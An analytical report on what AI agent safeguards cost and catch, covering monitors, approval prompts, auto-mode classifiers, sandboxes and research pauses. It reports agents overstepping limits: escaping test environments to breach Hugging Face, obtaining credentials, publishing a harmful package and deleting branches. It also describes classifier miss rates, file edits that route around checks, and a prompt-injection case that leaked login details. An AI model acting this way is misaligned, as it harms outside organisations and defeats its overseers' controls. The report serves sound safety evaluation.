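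Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and monitoring the riskiest agents most heavily. They cite network security, where operators may log only one packet in every 1,000. That works for measuring traffic flow, but it suits an agent that can do all its damage in one request poorly, because it would miss a single deletion 99.9% of the time. Logging every command that changes something, and sampling only those that read, would preserve more of the useful evidence.

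### Delay

OpenAI's monitors run alongside the agent, so training does not have to wait for an investigation to finish. This avoids nearly all delay, except when an alert leads to a pause. The drawback is that the agent can keep acting until someone or something stops it.

When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this replay has appeared. In a real case in September, a model reached the internet from an isolated environment. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

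Faster detection requires more frequent checks. For Codex and OpenAI's most advanced training runs, the company's reviewer reads an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes, which means at least 16 checks in an eight-hour session. If each of 16 evenly spaced checks read the session from the beginning, the reviewer would read 8.5 times as much text as in a single full reading. Reading only the newest part avoids this repetition, but it could miss a harm that builds up over several steps.

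Stopping a job takes time as well. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central switch for research jobs, prevents further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job needs output from a model. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

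An estimate of Control Room's computing costs would leave out staff time and downtime. Staff must link every research job that involves agents to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. Control Room also blocks all requests if it breaks down. If it were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, OpenAI would lose almost nine hours of research inference, even if no agent had misbehaved.

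### Answering the alerts

Before the software company adds the cascade, false alarms cost it $500 a week and computing costs $200. Labour can easily cost more than computing at a larger scale too. If a company runs a million commands a week and a person needs five minutes to clear each flag, a flag rate of 0.05% creates 42 hours of work a week, or about one full-time job. At 0.38%, the work takes eight people, and at 10% it takes more than 200. A monitor that uses twice the computing could pay for itself by flagging fewer harmless commands.

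There is little data on the staff costs of monitoring agents. Srikumar and Nguyen use evidence from cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. In security operations centres, 71% of staff report burnout. When reviewers are overloaded, the company still pays for the review, but the safeguard prevents a smaller share of the loss.

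Fast response also has a cost that does not depend on the number of alerts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on shift around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A company can save money by having staff on call at home, but someone must still be available at all hours. OpenAI can spread this cost over a very large amount of work. The software company, with about 100 flags a week, could not justify the expense and would have to accept slower responses at night or stop its agents when the programmers go home.

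A serious alert can cost far more than the $5 in the worked example. If three specialists, at $100 an hour each, spend half an hour on a false alarm, that costs $150. If they fail to clear one false alarm in ten within the time limit, and each resulting pause costs $5,000 in lost work, the average cost per false alarm rises to $650. A stricter rule for pausing prevents more harm but makes each false alarm more expensive.

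A company that buys a monitored agent from a developer may still have to do this work itself. For outside customers, OpenAI's system can sometimes pause a conversation, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Business customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams, but they must then staff the response themselves.

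## What does it cost to check an agent's actions, and what do the checks catch?

Verification makes an agent wait, unlike OpenAI's monitors, which investigate an agent while it keeps working. A person or a second AI model can approve each action before it runs. People can also review the finished work before the company uses it, but by then the agent's commands have already run. The most detailed public evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

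### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the programmer a command and stops the agent until the programmer answers. If each answer takes ten seconds and a programmer costs $60 an hour, approving the software company's 1,000 weekly commands costs $167. If the programmer checks each command carefully for a minute, the cost rises to $1,000, and the checks would have to prevent half of the company's $2,000 expected loss to break even. Neither figure includes the time a programmer needs to get back into interrupted work, or the hours an agent sits idle because nobody saw the prompt.

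People who answer many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look, because if one command in 100 is harmful, a perfectly attentive programmer would still approve 99% of them.

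Many users avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A company that relies on approval prompts may therefore have many programmers who never see them.

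Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

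For the software company, ten-second approvals would cost $167 a week. They would save $272 a week if they prevented 13.6% of the loss, but only $100 if they prevented 5%, in which case the company would be better off without them.

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own customer database is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% could also be partly because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even so, a developer protecting their own code would have to be several times more vigilant than the testers to catch most of these commands.

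In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this problem is inherent in the job. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging each of the agent's steps, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

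### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approval decisions to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. File reads and searches skip the classifier. Edits to files in the project folder also skip it because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

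The classifier is itself a cascade. The first stage gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. The second stage reviews only the actions the first one flags, and reasons before it decides. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

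In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

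In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a code change doesn't mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At the software company, adding the second stage would let through another $208 of harm a week but avoid about 80 false alarms. If each false alarm takes $5 of a programmer's time, avoiding them is worth $400. But if the agent just tries again, at a cost of perhaps 10 cents, avoiding them is worth only $8, less than the added harm, so the stricter first stage would be better on its own. However, at a rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would use up the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the agent would start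 interrupting people again.

The classifier costs the user little. Anthropic says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and in August it stopped charging subscribers on individual and team plans for them. Anthropic doesn't say how much delay the classifier adds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar approver, which reads the conversation and the proposed command. The approver took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision and cost 1.7 cents per task. At that speed, the software company's agents would spend 55 minutes a week waiting.

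In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so keeping the human prompts as well would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

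### How far to trust the August figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify changing the product's default setting, so each comparison deserves a close look.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and because the researchers had swapped them in, they may have been unrelated to the task. Both traits would make them easier to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Real overreach often looks like a sensible next step, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches subtle harms. It is, however, close to the 83% that Anthropic found on its 52 real cases.

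Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

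These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, the manual sessions would contain 63 serious harms and the automatic ones 72. Users also choose the mode, so some of the gap could come from manual users doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where a mistake is more likely to score 7 or above.

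The productivity figure has a similar problem. Auto mode's adopters on team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), but early adopters may already have been the heaviest users of agents. Still, even if auto mode increased useful output by only 2.5%, it would be worth about $60 a week for a programmer who costs $2,400 a week (40 hours at $60 an hour).

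The classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

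Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded with no permission checks. The models resisted almost all of the attacks on their own, so this test shows very little about what auto mode adds. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without the reviewer and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's results on prompt injection but wanted more independent confirmation.

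### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they gave Claude Code 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about what the agent could act on, such as asking it to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or old branches of code. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

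File edits explain part of this. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so auto mode missed all 51 unsafe edits. But even among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). It was more likely to block commands with many targets than a single precise command aimed at the wrong target.

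Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against applying its rates to everyday work. More than half of the state-changing actions were unsafe, and the researchers placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. The project folders also contained files that stood in for live systems. Many real project folders have no such files, though some contain server settings. Anthropic has also made improvements since the 81% was measured. Still, vague requests to tidy something up are ordinary, and Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

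In October, Wu and colleagues compared several approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the work causes harm. Without approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode, a quarter less. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the result reflects auto mode's rules and design more than the version that Anthropic's customers use. The run without approval also used different software around the agent, which may explain some of the drop in safely completed tasks.

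A further test used 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm only from 71.6% to 62.7%. A classifier that reads the command can't do much about such cases. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show.

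The system that Wu and colleagues propose first runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and has a language model judge whether those changes fit the request. If the model judges that they don't, the system restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% on the hidden-harm tasks and 6.7% on the others. The system wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks, whereas the same model without the record of changes blocked 61.8%. It cost 1.9 cents per task, 0.2 cents more than the text-only approver, which is a very good trade for these results. Each decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, and running each allowed command in the container added about half a second.

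The researchers tested their own system, partly on their own tasks, and no task included an attacker who had adapted to the system. Restoring a container can't reverse a payment or unsend a message, so the test run has to be cut off from the outside world.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful cases | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 actions | 94% stopped |
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 actions | 89% stopped |
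| Real overreaching actions (Anthropic) | 52 actions | 83% stopped |
| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 actions | 19% stopped |
| Risky coding tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 682 tasks | 25% fewer harmed |
| Harm hidden in a tool (Wu and colleagues) | 102 tasks | 12% fewer harmed |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the kind of harm tested. Auto mode does well when the danger is visible in the command and clearly outside the request, and badly when the command looks routine or the request is vague. A company should therefore expect a catch rate nearer the top of the table if its programmers give agents precise instructions than if they give vague ones like "clean up".

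The difference could decide whether the safeguard is worthwhile. Auto mode would prevent $1,780 of the software company's weekly loss at 89%, but $380 at 19%. The 20% false alarm rate that Ji and colleagues measured across all actions would also produce 196 false alarms a week. These would cost $980 if a programmer had to deal with each one, but only about $20 if the agent could recover by itself for 10 cents each time.

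### When people check what an agent did

A company can also let the agent finish and then have someone inspect its trace, the record of its steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

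In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once, such as working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that hit technical problems or ran out of time. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on screen contained two. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. The study had no comparison group without traces, so it doesn't show how many errors the traces helped people catch.

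For the last study, the researchers built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But if the result holds, the display speeds up review without helping people catch more errors, and the extra confidence could lead them to skip later checks. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

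Asking people less often, at better moments, may work better than giving them more to read. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue for placing checks before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, but the placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in only six. These counts cover only what was published, and companies may have controls they don't describe.

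Some evidence suggests that people do engage with larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch harmful plans.

### Reviewing finished code

Software companies traditionally have a second programmer read each pull request before it becomes part of the product. This can stop faulty code from reaching customers, but it takes skilled people's time, and agents increase the amount of code to review.

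*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer to 44.3. The study's main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, so AI accounts for only part of the increase.

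The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, about 11 had no human review. Later, over the same length of time, there were 310 pull requests for each of those 100, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

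The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with reviewer comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that people had little time for more careful review than that. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 44.3 pull requests a month costs $665 per developer, compared with $318 for 21.2. A company that budgets for AI tools but not for the extra review will probably get silent approvals instead.

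This company isn't alone in reviewing AI-assisted code lightly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. AI may not fully explain the lack of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also fell for changes that showed no trace of AI.

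He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps silent approvals and some of the lost human review had never caught much, or the AI reviewers caught the same faults. But these measures can miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and some faults take longer to surface than the study lasted. The company's records of reversed changes therefore can't show whether it saved reviewers' time with little harm to quality or only delayed the harm.

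## What does containment cost?

Unlike monitors and approval checks, containment can prevent harm even when no person or system recognises an action as dangerous. In February 2026, during a planned security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up but also told the agent to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request has little to catch here, because the prompt the user pasted in asked for the transfer. A rule that blocks connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the leak.

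Containment can also limit the loss from an action it doesn't prevent. Suppose an agent's command deletes the software company's customer database once a week, and each deletion costs $5,000. A monitor that stops 80% of these deletions leaves an average loss of $1,000 a week. If the company instead keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, each deletion costs perhaps $300 in time spent restoring files, even if nobody saw it happen. If losing the database cost $500,000, the expected weekly loss would be $100,000 with the monitor but still about $300 with the backup.

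This cap depends on the barrier working. If the agent also deleted the backup in one case out of 100, the expected loss in the $500,000 example would rise from $300 to about $5,300 a week. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter the company built itself.

### What each layer limits

A sandbox limits damage to files by running code in an isolated place. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in the project folder but not elsewhere on the computer. If the agent ruins the folder, the programmer can restore it from version control. However, as Anthropic acknowledges, the agent can still alter the code in that folder, so a harmful change could reach customers if nobody reviews it.

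Network limits prevent leaks, downloads of malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. Backups can't undo any of these. Most limits allow connections only to approved sites, but data can still leak through those sites. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic has since blocked uploads to other accounts.

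File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do inside a system it has to use. With a read-only password, it can look up customer records but can't delete them. Some sandboxes never contain the real password, so the agent can't leak it. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent has only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real credential when the agent contacts an approved site. The agent can still misuse that access, but a company can cap the loss from misuse. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each, the company can't lose more than $1,000 a day on refunds.

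Stopping an agent limits how long a loss can grow, so it helps with a slow leak but not with a deletion that takes nine seconds. Someone or something usually has to notice a problem first, although a company can also stop its agents as a precaution.

### Computing and waiting

Isolation takes time to start. The first four rows below show typical start-up times for several kinds, taken from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). A flaw in a shared kernel, the core of the operating system, can let an agent out.

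| Kind of isolation | How it works | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The operating system restricts one program | About 0.03 seconds |
| Container (Docker) | The agent has its own files but shares the computer's kernel | About 0.3 seconds |
| gVisor | A second kernel, written as an ordinary program, handles the agent's requests | About 0.2 seconds |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A small virtual machine has its own kernel | About 0.1 seconds |
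| Full desktop virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer | Under 30 seconds |

Wang and Zheng ran speed tests only on Docker and on their own tool, Sandlock, which starts in about 6 milliseconds. The other figures are rough, and *Tracekit Box* gives a slower startup time for Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Still, stronger isolation doesn't seem to add much startup time, since a microVM starts about as fast as a container.

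If the software company started a new container for each of its 1,000 weekly commands, its agents would wait five minutes a week. That costs $5 if a programmer on $60 an hour waits with them. The delay is more noticeable when an agent runs many short commands. At 30 commands a minute, starting containers adds nine seconds to each minute of work. The company can avoid most of this delay by keeping one container open for the whole session.

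Loading software can take much longer than setting up the isolation. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored locally took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox with one package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The last row of the table comes from *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple desktops. Copying the whole 52-gigabyte disk for each test took about five minutes, so the benchmark's virtual machines share one disk and store only their changes.

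Isolation overhead matters more when a developer starts many sandboxes at once. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a lightweight sandbox for training coding agents. It takes substantially less time to prepare than a container, but setting up the isolation still accounts for 35.3% of that time.

Once the agent is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about an agent system in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. One connection per response therefore adds at most 1% to the response time. Reading files in sequence is 20–40% slower, which could matter for an agent that spends hours compiling code. In Wang and Zheng's test, a database program in Docker handled about 76% as many requests as it did without isolation.

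### Upkeep and saved approvals

Staff have to decide what the agent is allowed to access and update those rules as its work changes. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If a programmer at the software company spends two hours a week on this, the work costs $120 a week, or 24 times as much as waiting for containers.

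Isolation can also cause faults. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out and left only the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that business customers use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they lose live monitoring, so containment weakened another safeguard.

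However, a sandbox can also save staff time, because an agent that can do little damage needs fewer approvals. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Ten-second approvals cost the software company $167 a week, so a reduction of that size would save $140. After subtracting $120 for upkeep and $5 for waiting, the company would save $15 a week, not counting the value of any harm the sandbox prevents.

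The 84% figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the product, and its employees may do different work from the software company's programmers. The saving also doesn't apply to programmers who already use auto mode or have switched the prompts off.

### Work the agent can no longer do

An agent without internet access can't download a tool it turns out to need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent used new software packages after its first step. The network limit wouldn't block all of these sessions, because some of the packages may already be on the machine, and a company can install common packages in advance or approve one trusted site for downloads. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often this problem would arise in similar work.

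The cost of a blocked task is the difference between having the agent do it and the next best option. If the software company's agent can't repair the live database at night, a programmer on call might spend two hours on it, at $120. The company should add the cost of any extra downtime, but not the full value of a working database, because the programmer will still restore it.

Containment blocks some work that would have made other people safer. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills because criminals could misuse them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks may also interrupt tasks that don't appear directly related to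 cybersecurity, especially long ones.

### Valuing a delay

When a company stops its agents, it loses the harmless work along with the harmful. The cost of the delay is:

value of the delayed work per week × weeks lost − value of the work done meanwhile

Suppose the software company's agents do $10,000 of work a week, net of running costs, and the company stops them for two weeks to move them to an isolated system. It loses $20,000 of work. If the programmers use the time for other tasks that are worth $12,000 more than what they would otherwise have done, the delay costs $8,000, as much as upkeep and waiting for containers cost over 64 weeks. The pause also avoids an expected $4,000 of harm over the two weeks, at the company's usual rate, which the analyst should count as a benefit.

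Delay is usually the largest cost because a pause can stop all of an agent's useful work, whereas a monitor or sandbox only makes that work somewhat more expensive. It is also the least certain cost, because nobody can observe what the company would have produced without the pause. The delay would cost $2,000 if the programmers' other tasks were worth $18,000, but $16,000 if those tasks were worth $4,000.

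The estimate also depends on whether the developer loses the delayed income or receives it later. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 million a week for a year. If a rival's model will end those sales on a fixed date, launching two weeks late costs $2 million. If the whole year of sales shifts by two weeks, the developer loses only two weeks' interest on $52 million, about $200,000 at 10% a year.

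### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

OpenAI provides the largest public example of such a delay. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had broken out during the Hugging Face incident, it shut down the service that runs agents' code during training. It soon restored a more limited version, then checked each job before letting it resume. Some reinforcement learning on its upcoming models resumed after a two-week pause, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting in September.

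On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the allocation of GPUs, the chips that train and run models, fell by a further 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the computing "moved rather than stopped". The percentages imply that the other models already had about three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

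OpenAI's computing fell by 2%, but the value of its research may have fallen by more. For every 100 GPUs that had been working on Astra, about 59 stopped, and OpenAI put about 50 more to work on other models. If an hour of that other work was worth 90% as much as an hour on Astra, the loss was equivalent to taking 14 GPUs off Astra. If it was worth half as much, the loss was equivalent to taking off 34. OpenAI doesn't provide the information needed to choose between these figures, though researchers probably had reasons for preferring Astra.

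The 59.2% is also a poor measure of how much ordinary research stopped. OpenAI had already restricted Astra before 7 August, and most of the computing Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. The figures cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar amount.

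### Anthropic's pauses and reassigned engineers

Anthropic also paused work after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some remained on hold at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the pauses in training to add real-time monitoring as well as strengthen its sandboxes, so containment accounts for only part of the delay.

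Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, before the summer's incidents, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If all 150 engineers were away for 12 weeks and each cost $8,000 a week, their time would have cost $14.4 million. The features they would have built may have been worth more, but an analyst should count either the engineers' pay or the lost features, not both, because the pay would have bought the features. Only part of the total is a cost of containing agents, because reliability and privacy work has other benefits.

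Both companies had to add isolation to systems already in use, so their delays are a poor guide to the cost of planning it from the start. If the software company could keep its agents working while it built the isolated system, it would still pay for the engineering but could avoid most of the $8,000 cost of the delay. Until the system was ready, it would still face the usual $2,000 a week in expected losses.

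## How often do agents cause harm, and how large are the losses?

The software company's expected loss of $2,000 a week assumes that one command in 100 does harm and that each harm costs $200. Those numbers are invented, and a real company has to estimate both the frequency of harm and its severity, which is the average loss per harmful action. Errors in the two estimates multiply. If one command in 500 did harm at $100 each, the expected loss would be 20 cents per command, and the safeguard would waste money, because it breaks even at an expected loss of 88 cents per command. If one in 50 did harm at $400 each, the expected loss would be $8 per command, and the safeguard would save far more than it costs.

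### Harms per what?

A frequency is the number of harms divided by the number of chances for harm, such as actions, sessions or agents. News reports can supply the number of harms that became public. Only the companies that run or sell agents can supply the number of chances, and they seldom publish it. Without it, it is unclear whether Manifold's 59 incidents came from a million agent actions, which would be alarming, or a trillion, which would be reassuring.

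Public incident databases don't fill this gap. For example, OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an entry in a database that classifies incidents from news articles. Such a database doesn't record how many agents worked without trouble, or any harms that journalists didn't hear about.

The rate of harm also depends on whether it is measured per command or per session. If 1% of commands do harm, independently of one another, and a session contains 50 commands, about 40% of sessions include at least one harmful command. A company that multiplied its number of commands by 40% instead of 1% would overstate its expected loss about 40-fold.

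It can also be unclear what counts as one harm. The attack on Hugging Face was a single incident, but according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the research organisation METR found that 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 separate events. An insurer would probably count one loss, while an engineer testing a monitor would count each action.

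### Four cases from 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented incident. Over the weekend of 11 July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests gained access to some of Hugging Face's private data and to login credentials for its internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected servers and replace the stolen credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement, and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The disclosure does not estimate the financial cost of the attack or the response.

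Other companies' safeguards made part of the repair harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and wrongly blocked the requests. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

OpenAI also suffered losses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that heavy use by the agents crashed an internal software service on 4 July, and that agents later gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, about a week after the break-in. The research pauses that followed were probably its largest loss.

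The attack led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to go further into the company's systems. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

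Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic said it was helping them with repairs, but it did not publish a repair time or cost.

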